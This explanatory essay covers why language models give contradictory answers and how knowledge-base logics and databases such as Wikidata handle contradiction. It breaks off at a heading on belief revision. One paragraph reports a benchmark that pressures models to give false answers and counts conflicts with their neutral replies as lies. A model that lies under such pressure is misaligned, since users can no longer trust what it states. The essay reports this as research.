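# When language models contradict themselves: ignorance, error or something else, and what to do about it

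## What does it mean for a language model to contradict itself?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that continues text. People ask it questions and get answers in ordinary language, so they naturally read an answer as the model's view. But the answers sometimes conflict. A model may give one date for an event and a different date when asked again, or accept a claim in English and reject it in French. When a person gives conflicting answers, this usually suggests doubt, a mistake or dishonesty, and a few more questions will often settle which. It is not obvious that any of these words applies to a language model.

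### How a model arrives at an answer

What a model retains from training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Researchers call the information in them parametric knowledge. An answer also depends on the context, which is all the text the model is given when it answers, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or search results.

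From weights and context together the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. A formula called softmax, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets out, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $T$ is a setting called temperature. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Many current models write out their reasoning in the same way before they answer, so two runs may differ in their reasoning as well as their conclusion.

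In an invented example, someone asks a model when a certain bridge opened. They ask ten times, in the same words and each time in a fresh conversation. The answer is 1932 seven times and 1934 three times. The bridge opened on a single day, so the question has only one right answer. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) lists different dates for the same event among the inconsistencies it found in real models.

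The formula shows how the split can arise. Suppose that each year is a single token, that 1932 and 1934 are the only possible answers, and that their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.7 and 0.3. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.84 and 0.16, while raising it to 2 changes them to 0.60 and 0.40. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of 1932 approaches 1. The same weights and the same question can therefore produce varying answers or the same answer every time, depending on a setting unrelated to the bridge. The tally of seven 1932s and three 1934s is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that gave both years equal probability would still produce it in about 12% of such trials.

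Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He, describes a test in which an open-weight Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He traces the variation to the load on the server. A busy server processes more requests together, and the size of this batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

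This computing noise matters most when the next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise across several chips and models and found that it significantly affected token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had almost no effect on those near 0 or 1. The bridge example falls within the 0.2 to 0.8 range.

None of this explains why the model's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, a forum post about an early OpenAI model, conjectures that if two versions of a text are equally common in the training data, the model will probably choose between them at random or follow whichever fits the style of the prompt. On that account, the bridge answers could reflect a disagreement among the model's sources. They could equally reflect how little any source said about the bridge, and the ten answers would look the same in both cases.

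### Statement, belief and truth

A stated belief is a claim that a model presents as true in its output, whether or not the claim reflects an inner belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase in much the same way, for a response sampled from the model when it is given a context and a question about what it believes. It notes in a footnote that the response may not match what is inside the model.

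The words "puts forward as true" exclude a good deal of text. Philosophers have long noted that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd as an assertion, even though both halves could be true, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The sentence no longer sounds absurd if the speaker is only reading the first half off a worksheet. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences of this kind and found that most of them track this difference. On average, acceptance of the odd sentence rose by 40 points when the speaker was reading aloud, or by 53 points when the models reasoned first. This is evidence about how models judge other speakers, not about whether their own output amounts to assertion.

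A contradiction is a pair of stated beliefs of one model that cannot both be true. At least one must be false, and both may be. Contradictions can be identified without knowing the facts, so *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can define self-contradiction within a dialogue "regardless of ground truth". The study had models play a version of twenty questions, in which the model secretly picks a target and answers yes or no. A model contradicts itself if its answers rule each other out. Its secret target may also drift, say from an Arctic bear to a panda, while every answer so far remains true of both animals. The paper treats this hidden drift as a different failure, and it isn't a contradiction by the definition above because the model's statements don't conflict.

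A language model is ignorant on a question when it doesn't know the answer, even if it guesses correctly. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reviews five philosophical accounts of knowledge and applies them to language models. Two of these accounts don't count a lucky guess as knowledge, one because a guess is not a belief and the other because it is a belief without justification. A model is in error when it holds a false claim to be true, which requires more than stating the claim.

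A false statement need not express a false belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a model states from what it believes and from what is true. They ask a model about a fact in neutral terms, then put it in a situation that rewards a false answer, and compare the two replies. If the replies conflict, they count a lie rather than a mistake, whether or not the neutral reply is true. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives without pressure, provided that it stays consistent across related questions. If a model's neutral answers conflict, they record it as having "no belief". This is a sensible enough scoring rule, but it settles by definition a question that the bridge example leaves open.

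A model can also say something false that it doesn't believe when nothing is pressing it to deceive. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) credited a model with knowing an answer only if it gave that answer in all six attempts. One small model, Mistral 7B, correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when an instruction to be entirely factual and precise was added to the prompt. It seems unlikely that a request for accuracy gave the model a new belief about the trench. Simhi and colleagues call such cases "error", by which they mean that the model had the right answer stored all along. This is nearly the opposite of error as defined above.

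### Kinds of contradiction

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify these contradictions. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the research and found various narrow definitions, some of them incompatible with each other. The categories below are based on what changes between one statement and the next.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated question | The model answers 1932 and then, to the same question in the same words, 1934. |
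| Paraphrase | "When did the bridge open?" gets 1932; "What was the bridge's opening year?" gets 1934. |
| Negation | The model says yes to "Did the bridge open in 1932?" and yes to "Is it false that the bridge opened in 1932?" |
| Failed implication | The model says that the bridge opened in 1932 and denies that it opened before 1933. |
| Change of language | The model says 1932 in English and 1934 in French. |
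| Change within a conversation | The model says 1932 at the start and 1934 twenty turns later, without mentioning its first answer. |
| Answer against later check | The model says 1932, then says no when the user asks whether 1932 is correct. |
| Word against action | The model says 1932 but files a photograph of the opening under 1934. |

Repeating a question and rewording it test different things. Novikova and colleagues warn that repetition at a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, because it makes the model produce tokens it normally wouldn't. At a temperature near zero, a conflict between the answers to two wordings is harder to attribute to random sampling.

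Questions that don't have yes-or-no answers can also be negated. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question with its answer to the negated question, and finds that models often give the same answer to both. The bridge model would do this if it answered 1932 both to "In what year did the bridge open?" and to "Name a year in which the bridge did not open."

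When one claim implies another, a model contradicts itself only if it asserts the first and denies the second. If it says that a bridge opened in 1932 and then that it cannot tell whether the bridge was open in 1933, it has failed to draw an inference but has not yet contradicted itself. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. That is a fair question about knowledge, but a footballer can live outside his club's city, so a model that got the second fact wrong would not strictly have contradicted the first.

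A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so a change in its answer comes from the added context. Geng and colleagues asked models the same question before and after a debate, an attempt at persuasion or a long reading task, and recorded how often the answer changed. Some of these changes are desirable. If the user produces the bridge's opening programme and the model says it was wrong about 1932, it has withdrawn its first claim and no longer stands behind both.

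Research that has a model produce an answer and then asks the same model whether that answer is correct goes back at least to *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023). *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes the ideal consistent model as one that never generates a response it believes to be incorrect.

Calling a mismatch between a model's words and its actions a contradiction stretches the definition, because an action such as filing a photograph doesn't state a claim. An observer has to infer one. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses the economists' distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. Geng and colleagues similarly compare a model's stated support for veganism with the restaurant it picks. Inferring a claim from a choice is less strict than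 logical deduction, since there may be other reasons for the choice.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can be accurate on most questions and still contradict itself across equivalent wordings. A model can also be consistent and wrong, for example if it always says that a bridge opened in 1934 when it opened in 1932.

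### Differences that are not contradictions

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) starts from Aristotle's principle of non-contradiction, under which a thing cannot both have and lack an attribute "at the same time and in the same respect". Because of those qualifications, many apparent conflicts are not contradictions. If a bridge opened to trains in 1932 and to cars in 1934, the question "When did it open?" is ambiguous, and both years are correct in some respect. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that their source text cannot settle, classifies ambiguity and contradiction separately. A passage that uses "bat" in two senses is ambiguous, while one in which two credible sources give different dates for the same treaty is contradictory.

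Other answers that seem to conflict may both be true because the facts changed between them. A model that called the bridge open last year and calls it closed today may have been right both times. Some answers differ only in detail, such as "Queens" and "New York City" for Feynman's birthplace, since Queens is part of New York City.

A model also makes no claim of its own when it writes lines for a declared role. If a user asks for a scene in which a tour guide gets the date wrong, and the model writes "1934" in the guide's lines, it has not put 1934 forward as true, any more than the speaker with the worksheet has. Ren and colleagues leave clear role-play out of their benchmark. This exception applies only when the user knows about the role. When an operator's hidden instructions assign the model a character, the user has every reason to take the character's statements as the model's own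 claims.

### Diagnoses and remedies

The bridge answers allow three diagnoses. The model may not know when the bridge opened and be guessing. It may hold a false belief about the date. Or it may be wrong to describe the model as having beliefs about the date at all. *GPT-3, belief, and consistency* compares asking what the model believes to asking what a library believes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a program trained only to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about how tokens go together. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), however, concludes that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models. There are also three candidate remedies. The model can retract its earlier statement, acknowledging that it was wrong, with or without replacing it. The developer can retrain the model, changing its weights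 in order to change what it states. Or someone can disclose the problem by telling users, or the people whom the answers affect, that the model's statements on the matter conflict or are unreliable.

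## What do idealised accounts of a knowledge base require?

People use the words "ignorance", "error" and "contradiction" loosely about each other, but the words have much sharper meanings when applied to a knowledge base, a simpler kind of program than a language model. In the idealised theory of knowledge bases, they are separate conditions, with an exact account of how each arises and how much damage it does. The theory also sets a very high standard, which some of the researchers who built it did not think a real knowledge base had to meet.

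### Telling and asking

A knowledge base is a store of statements that people can add to and query. *The Logic of Knowledge Bases* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2022) describes a system that receives the facts it needs and infers the rest by formal reasoning, without a program written for each task. Course slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) illustrate this with two small programs that report the colours of things. The first has a line of code for each answer (white for snow, green for grass, yellow for the sky). The second gives the same answers but gets them from a separate list, which contains the colours of snow, sky and vegetation, the fact that grass consists of vegetation, and a rule that a thing has the colour of its material. Only the second program has a knowledge base, and its list has no entry for the colour of grass because that follows from the other entries.

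*Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) proposed describing knowledge bases by what people can tell them and ask them, ignoring the data structures inside. The theory is therefore relevant to language models, which people also tell and ask things, even though their information is spread over billions of weights rather than stored as a readable list of sentences.

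### The worlds that a knowledge base leaves open

*The logic of knowledge bases* (Motta, 2002), a review of the first edition of Levesque and Lakemeyer's book, explains that they represent what a knowledge base knows at a given moment as a set of possible worlds. Each possible world is one complete way that things could be. The set, which they call the epistemic state, contains every world consistent with what the knowledge base holds.

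An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) shows how this works. Zoe wants to feed the hen in the yard, but only if there is no dog. Two yes-or-no facts matter to her, so there are four possible worlds: hen and dog, hen only, dog only, and neither. She can't see the yard. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. When she hears clucking, she can rule out the two worlds without a hen. She knows that there is a hen, because there is one in both remaining worlds, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog, because those worlds differ on that.

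A knowledge base about the yard would work in the same way. If $e$ is its epistemic state and $p$ is a plain statement about the yard, then telling it $p$ removes the worlds in which $p$ is false, and asking it about $p$ checks the worlds that remain:

$$\text{TELL}(p, e) = \{w \in e : p \text{ is true in } w\}$$

$$\text{ASK}(p, e) = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } p \text{ is true in every } w \in e \\ \text{no} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

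The answer "no" means that the knowledge base does not know $p$, which is weaker than knowing that $p$ is false. A knowledge base that contains only information about the hen answers "no" to both "There is a dog" and "There is no dog". In this theory, those two answers together mean that it does not know whether there is a dog.

### Veridicality and consistency

Let $Kp$ mean that the knowledge base knows $p$, and let $\neg p$ mean that $p$ is false. The first requirement is veridicality, which means that if the knowledge base knows $p$, then $p$ is true.

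$$Kp \rightarrow p$$

The second is consistency: the knowledge base never knows both $p$ and $\neg p$.

$$\neg(Kp \wedge K\neg p)$$

Veridicality implies consistency. Every statement in a veridical knowledge base is true, and $p$ and $\neg p$ cannot both be true, so the knowledge base cannot contain both.

A knowledge base can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose the yard is empty and the clucking comes from a recording, but someone hears it and tells the knowledge base that there is a hen. Two worlds remain, both with a hen in them, so the knowledge base will never contradict itself about the yard, even though there is no hen. Brachman and Levesque's list of colours, which includes a yellow sky, is also consistent but wrong.

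In terms of possible worlds, a knowledge base is veridical if the worlds it leaves open always include the actual one, and consistent if it leaves open at least one world. A veridical knowledge base is therefore consistent, but a consistent one may rule out the actual world.

A contradiction proves that a knowledge base contains a falsehood, but finding no contradiction is only weak evidence that its contents are true.

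### What follows from a contradiction

One false statement in a knowledge base usually does limited harm, just as the false statement that the sky is yellow doesn't affect the answer about grass. A contradiction is much worse if the knowledge base reasons by classical logic, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone tells a knowledge base that a certain bridge opened in 1932, that it opened in 1934, and that it opened only once. The last two statements imply that it did not open in 1932. Let $p$ be "The bridge opened in 1932" and let $q$ be any unrelated claim, such as "The bridge is made of glass".

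1. The knowledge base holds $p$.
2. From $p$ it can infer "$p$ or $q$", since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is true.
3. The knowledge base also holds $\neg p$.
4. From "$p$ or $q$" and $\neg p$ it can infer $q$, since one half has to be true and the first half is not.

People accept each step in other settings. Someone who knows that her keys are in her coat or in the car looks in the car once she finds that they are not in the coat. Her reasoning is sound because she had some reason to believe the "or" statement apart from believing that the keys were in the coat. In the derivation above, the only support for "$p$ or $q$" was $p$, which step 4 then treats as false.

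The same result appears in terms of worlds. There is no possible world in which the bridge both opened and did not open in 1932, so the epistemic state is empty. ASK answers "yes" when a statement is true in every remaining world, and when no worlds remain, every statement meets that condition. The knowledge base therefore answers "yes" to both "The bridge is made of glass" and its negation. It gives these answers however many statements it holds, so its answers no longer carry any information about what people told it. TELL can't repair this because it can only remove worlds, so someone has to remove a statement instead.

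Ignorance and contradiction are therefore opposite extremes in this theory, because an ignorant knowledge base has too many worlds left and a contradictory one has none. An idealised knowledge base that lacks the bridge's opening date will not give 1932 on one occasion and 1934 on another, because it answers "no" to both. A language model might give both, because it can guess. But a model that gives two dates for a bridge does not go on to affirm that the bridge is made of glass, as a contradictory knowledge base would. So its answers are not simply everything that follows by classical logic from whatever its weights store.

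### Completeness

A knowledge base can meet both requirements while containing little information. If it is empty, all the worlds are still open, including the actual one, so it is veridical and consistent but has no information about the yard. A complete knowledge base settles every question that its language can express, so for each $p$ it holds either $p$ or $\neg p$. Motta notes that complete knowledge leaves a single world. His example of incomplete knowledge is a system that knows that Mary has a teacher but not who the teacher is.

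The table applies these distinctions to the yard, on the assumption that there really is a hen and no dog.

| What people tell the knowledge base | Worlds left open | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| There is a hen. | Hen and dog; hen only | True but incomplete |
| There is a hen. There is no dog. | Hen only | True and complete |
| There is a hen. There is a dog. | Hen and dog | Complete and consistent, but partly false |
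| There is a hen. There is no hen. | None | Inconsistent |

The inconsistent knowledge base in the last row also counts as complete under the definition just given, because it holds every statement. This is another reason not to treat completeness alone as a virtue.

Designers often deal with gaps by adopting the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter put into logical form in 1978. Under this assumption, any simple positive statement that does not follow from the knowledge base counts as false. It works well for a staff database with a record for every employee, where a missing name means the person doesn't work there. If the personnel office is a week behind with its records, the assumption turns ignorance into error, and the system reports that a new employee doesn't work there.

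The closed-world assumption can turn ignorance into contradiction. Lecture slides from UNSW Sydney describe a card player who knows that Jane holds the ace of spades or the ace of hearts, but not which. Neither "Jane holds the ace of spades" nor "Jane holds the ace of hearts" follows from what the player knows, so the assumption counts both as false. This contradicts the player's knowledge that Jane holds at least one of them, and makes a consistent knowledge base inconsistent. Later versions of the assumption avoid this problem, and some systems apply it only to the parts of a knowledge base that somebody has vouched for as complete.

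A more cautious approach is to reason about what the knowledge base doesn't know, without drawing conclusions about the world. $Kp$ means that a knowledge base knows at least $p$, and it might also know $q$. *Multi-Agent Only Knowing* discusses Levesque's operator $O$, where $Op$ means that $p$ is all the agent knows. If the "or" statement is all the card player knows about Jane's hand, we can conclude that the player doesn't know that Jane has the ace of spades, but not that she doesn't have it.

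### Logical omniscience

*Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023), which works within Levesque's approach, points out that an agent that knows only a certain knowledge base also knows everything it entails. This follows from defining knowledge by possible worlds. If $p$ entails $q$, then $q$ is true in every world in which $p$ is true, so any agent that knows $p$ must know $q$. It knows every logical truth too, however complicated. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the main complaint against epistemic logic.

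No person meets this standard, and computers have trouble with it too. The most direct way to check whether one statement follows from others is to try every combination of truth values. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts give more than a billion combinations. There are cleverer methods, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case.

An agent that isn't omniscient can be inconsistent without noticing. Suppose a knowledge base contains the statements that a certain bridge in the county opened in 1932, that every bridge in the county that opened before 1933 charges a toll, and that this bridge charges none. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. An omniscient knowledge base would infer from the first two that the bridge charges a toll, which openly contradicts the third. A reasoner with limited time might not make that inference, and so might keep all three statements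 for years.

Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* founded this way of modelling knowledge, saw the difficulty from the start. He wrote that we can't infer that someone knows $q$ merely because it follows from something else they know, as they may not see the connection. He also thought we shouldn't call people inconsistent for knowing the axioms of a mathematical theory but being unable to state its distant consequences, because the word suggests that they are irrational or dishonest. Instead, he proposed calling it "indefensible" for them to deny such a consequence. As the encyclopedia reports, critics objected that "indefensible" describes a flaw in a proposition, when the flaw is in the agent's limited reasoning. Hintikka later allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain a contradiction that the agent has not detected and so has not ruled out.

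### Levesque's logic of explicit and implicit belief

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, argued that nobody had properly described the kind of belief a knowledge base involves. He chose the word "belief" because the contents of a knowledge base typically don't have to be true. He distinguished explicit beliefs, which an agent actually holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. Omniscience is a reasonable assumption about implicit belief, but explicit belief needs a weaker logic.

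He got this weaker logic by replacing possible worlds with what he called situations. In a possible world, every statement is either true or false and none is both. A situation can support the truth of a statement, or its falsity, or neither, or both. (The same four possibilities appear in Nuel Belnap's logic for computers with conflicting sources.) An agent's explicit beliefs leave open a set of situations, and the rules are these:

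- The agent explicitly believes $p$, written $Bp$, if every situation in the set supports the truth of $p$.
- A situation supports the truth of $\neg p$ if it supports the falsity of $p$.
- A situation supports the truth of "$p$ or $q$" if it supports the truth of $p$ or the truth of $q$.
- The agent implicitly believes $p$, written $Lp$, if $p$ is true in every possible world that agrees with everything supported by at least one of the situations.

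Now take an agent whose explicit beliefs leave open a single situation, which supports both the truth and the falsity of "The bridge opened in 1932" and supports nothing about whether the bridge is made of glass. With $p$ and $q$ as before, the agent believes $p$, and it believes $\neg p$. It does not believe $q$:

$$Bp \wedge B\neg p \wedge \neg Bq$$

The derivation of everything from a contradiction now fails at step 4. Step 2 still holds, because the situation supports $p$ and the agent therefore believes "$p$ or $q$". But the situation supports both "$p$ or $q$" and $\neg p$ without supporting $q$. The agent can therefore have contradictory beliefs about when a bridge was built and still have sensible beliefs about what the bridge is made of.

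The contradiction makes the agent implicitly believe everything. No possible world agrees with a situation in which the bridge both did and did not open in 1932, so there is no world in which a sentence could turn out false. The logic keeps the contradiction from spreading by limiting what the agent actually concludes, but it does not change what follows from the agent's beliefs in classical logic.

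The same approach avoids treating agents as omniscient. An agent need not explicitly believe even "The bridge opened in 1932 or it did not", because a situation may leave both possibilities open. Motta reports that Levesque and Lakemeyer's later treatment of explicit belief also makes it possible to work out very efficiently what an agent explicitly believes, even when the language is very expressive.

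In this logic, an agent that believes $p$ and believes $\neg p$ must also believe the single statement "$p$ and $\neg p$", which most people with two conflicting beliefs would reject as soon as they heard it. The logic also gives a strange account of people who fail to draw a conclusion. Suppose that an agent believes both $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$", which the logic treats as "$\neg p$ or $q$". Every situation that the agent leaves open then supports $q$ or supports both $p$ and $\neg p$. So the agent can miss the conclusion $q$ only by leaving open a situation that supports both $p$ and $\neg p$. Someone who hasn't put two facts together doesn't seem to be doing that.

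*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* extended Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. It also introduced a second logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. This explains some gaps in an agent's beliefs more naturally, since a person who has never heard of tolls will not draw conclusions about them.

### Which requirements belong to knowledge and which to belief

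The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement that knowledge is veridical, meaning that only true propositions can be known. It says that for Hintikka, among others, the main difference between knowledge and belief is that beliefs can be false. Many computer scientists use the word "know" more loosely. Motta finds it "a bit disconcerting" that an agent in Levesque and Lakemeyer's book can know something false, and he concludes that they are really modelling belief. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* notes that this is easily changed by stipulating that the epistemic state includes the real world, which ensures that whatever the agent knows is true.

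Knowledge has to be consistent because it has to be true. For belief, consistency is a separate assumption, and logicians disagree about whether to make it. The encyclopedia says that they typically do, and the usual logic of belief includes it as an axiom. In the logic that *Multi-Agent Only Knowing* takes over from Levesque, the worlds an agent considers possible don't have to include the actual one, so its beliefs can be false. There may also be no such worlds, so its beliefs can be inconsistent. The paper acknowledges that such a logic is more typical of belief than of knowledge. Levesque's 1984 logic goes further and describes an agent with contradictory beliefs whose other beliefs are still worth asking about. Consistency therefore looks more like a standard for judging beliefs than a condition for having any.

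Neither knowledge nor belief is complete, since people know and believe a great deal while leaving most questions open. Nor is either logically omniscient in the ordinary sense of "know" and "believe", though logical omniscience does describe what someone's knowledge or beliefs imply. So if a language model states both that a bridge opened in 1932 and that it did not, it cannot know both things, but the logic allows it to believe both.

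## How do practical knowledge bases cope with contradictions and falsehoods?

In classical logic, a knowledge base that contains one contradiction supports every answer. Yet large knowledge bases in daily use contain millions of conflicts and still give useful answers, partly because their software draws very few inferences, and partly because people have devised ways to mark, undo or work around conflicts. None of these methods detects a false statement that conflicts with nothing else in the knowledge base.

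### Conflicts in Wikidata

Wikidata, a companion to Wikipedia, is a free database that anyone can edit. It held over 113 million items in August 2024 (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024, *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*). An item may be a person, a place, a gene or an idea. Each statement connects an item to a value through a property, as when "country of citizenship" connects Lionel Messi to Argentina. Items belong to classes, and narrower classes such as "artificial lake" come under broader ones such as "lake".

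Wikidata's editors can declare two classes disjoint, meaning that nothing should belong to both. When Doğan and Patel-Schneider checked these declarations, they covered 7,027 pairs of classes. For 51 of the pairs, they found classes that were subclasses of both. "Bow", for example, was a subclass of both "gun" and "draft weapon". They counted the classes and items that fell under both classes in each pair, and the counts added up to 10,037,375 violations.

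There are far fewer mistakes than violations, because a misplaced class also misplaces everything under it. The violations traced back to 14,480 "culprits", the most general classes at which each conflict appears. Of these, 10,656 were kinds of gene. Editors had used "gene" both for a sequence of bases, which is abstract, and for a physical molecule. Removing the links that put "gene" under "abstract entity" would clear all 10,656.

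Many of the errors seem to come from editors reading a class's label without checking its place in the hierarchy. "Food waste" can mean discarded food or the act of discarding it, and editors had placed the class under both meanings. Lakes were classed as natural objects, which made artificial lakes both natural and artificial. Someone had put "linguistic rights activist" under "social movement". Few of the errors came from vandalism. Some rules were themselves wrong, such as one that divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, which left no place for a seaplane.

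Other rules, called property constraints, limit how editors use a property. A type constraint on "occupation", for instance, lists the kinds of thing that can have one. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) tested five sorts of constraint on data up to January 2021. It found that 0.08% of statements broke a type constraint that the community had marked as mandatory. The rate was 0.76% for ordinary type constraints and 20% for suggested ones. Not all violations are contradictions, since some constraints are broken when a required statement is missing. A high rate can also mean that the rule is out of date. All 64 uses of the property "towards" broke a rule that restricted it to transport stops, and in 28 of them editors had used it to record which way blood flows in a vein.

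The single-value constraint, which allows an item only one value for a property, is the closest to the bridge example. In *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues counted 2.8 million violations of such constraints in 2019 and 95 million in 2023. These figures exaggerate the growth in conflicting data, because most new violations across all the constraint types they studied came from newly created constraints. Their query also counts ordered pairs of values, so an item with three values adds six to the total.

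The choice of rule matters even more in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025). Zhao and Takeda count an item as an error if it is both a member of one meaningful class and a subclass of another. By that standard, at least 40% of the items they sampled were wrong in most subject areas, and nearly all were wrong in some. They caution that rules this strict don't measure how much of Wikidata is reliable.

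These conflicts don't lead to arbitrary conclusions, because Wikidata's software doesn't use the constraints as premises. *Wikidata on MARS* (2020) explains that constraints don't directly add to the meaning of Wikidata's statements and only signal that something is questionable. A program reports the violation, and a person decides what to do. Until then, if a bridge has two opening years, both stay on record.

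### Conflicts in Wikipedia

Wikipedia is harder to check than a formal knowledge base because it is ordinary text, so a checker must first extract separate claims from the articles and work out what each one refers to. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a program that uses a language model to search Wikipedia for passages that might contradict a given claim. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 claims drawn at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024, and manual checks confirmed 23 as inconsistent, or 3.3% of the sample.

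They describe this as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some conflicts, but "at least 3.3%" is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since their 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%. For the whole encyclopedia, that would mean 37.6 to 121.9 million conflicting facts. The headline figure in Bayer's *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, an article for the Wikipedia community's newspaper, is close to the middle of this range.

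In one conflict, François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but the article on the title gave 1492 as the year of its creation. Semnani and colleagues also collected a larger set of 331 conflicts, 54.7% of which were numerical. In 23%, the two figures differed by one unit, often a year. The researchers attribute such conflicts to outdated information, human error, and editors who don't know what is in related articles.

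Nearly half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were false alarms. The systems the researchers tested often mistook one person or place for another with the same name, and sometimes treated rounding or a change over time as a contradiction. The best fully automatic system scored 75.1% on a measure on which guessing scores 50%. So people still have to decide which of the conflicts a program flags are real.

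### Belnap's four values

In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that takes in statements from several fairly reliable sources that sometimes disagree. He proposed that, for each statement, the computer record separately whether any source has called it true and whether any source has called it false, which gives four possible values.

Suppose a county register lists a bridge as having opened in 1932, and a newspaper reports that it didn't open that year. Both sources state that the bridge crosses river R and doesn't carry trains.

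| Value | Told true? | Told false? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True only | Yes | No | The bridge crosses river R. |
| False only | No | Yes | The bridge carries trains. |
| Both | Yes | Yes | The bridge opened in 1932. |
| Neither | No | No | The bridge is made of glass. |

As in Levesque's logic, the dispute about 1932 does not affect the statement about glass. But combining statements can hide the dispute. An "or" statement counts as told true if either part does, and as told false only if both parts do. "The bridge opened in 1932 or it is made of glass" therefore has the value "true only", although its only support is a disputed statement.

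The scheme also assumes that every source reports only "true" or "false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* considers a server that gets information from computers of Belnap's kind. One computer may report that a statement is true only, and another that it is both true and false. If the server recorded this as "both", it would lose the fact that one computer had no conflicting information. The server needs 16 values to keep all such combinations apart, and a computer that receives reports from such servers needs 65,536.

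Belnap's method records disagreement faithfully, but it doesn't show which source to believe, so someone who needs the year for a plaque learns only that the sources conflict. Researchers have since used its four values to score language models.

### Reason maintenance

A program can do more if it records why it holds each statement. Jon Doyle described such a program in 1979 and called it a truth maintenance system. "Reason maintenance" is a better name, since the program keeps track of reasons and cannot check whether anything is true. With the bridge it works like this:

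1. The program stores "The bridge opened in 1932" with the county register as the reason, and "The bridge opened in 1934" with a newspaper as the reason.
2. It has a rule that every bridge in the county that opened before 1933 charges a toll. It infers that this bridge charges a toll, and records the rule and the 1932 date as the reasons.
3. Another rule says that a bridge has only one opening year. The two dates break this rule, so the program notes a contradiction and follows the recorded reasons back to the register and the newspaper.
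4. The program or its user withdraws one of these sources, say the register.
5. The 1932 date has now lost its only reason, so the program stops holding it. It stops holding the statement about the toll as well.

If the program also had a photograph of a toll booth on the bridge, it would keep the statement about the toll at step 5, because the statement would still have a reason. The program must not accept circular support, in which two statements' only remaining reasons are each other. It stores the withdrawn statements, so it can restore the 1932 date and the toll together if the register turns out to be right.

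Step 4 requires a choice that the recorded reasons may not settle. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version postpones the choice by labelling each statement with the sets of assumptions that support it. The toll follows if the register is right, and the 1934 date follows if the newspaper is right. A user can see what follows from trusting each source before choosing between them.

Wikipedia records the reasons for its claims as citations, but it doesn't automatically revise a claim when the cited source is discredited. *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short* (2025), quoted by Bayer, examined 1,181 citations of retracted scientific papers. It classed 71.6% as problematic, either because editors had added them before the retraction or because the article didn't mention the retraction. These citations stayed in place for a median of more than three and a half years. A bot marks retracted papers in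 the reference lists, but an editor still has to rewrite the sentences that relied on them.

### Belief revision

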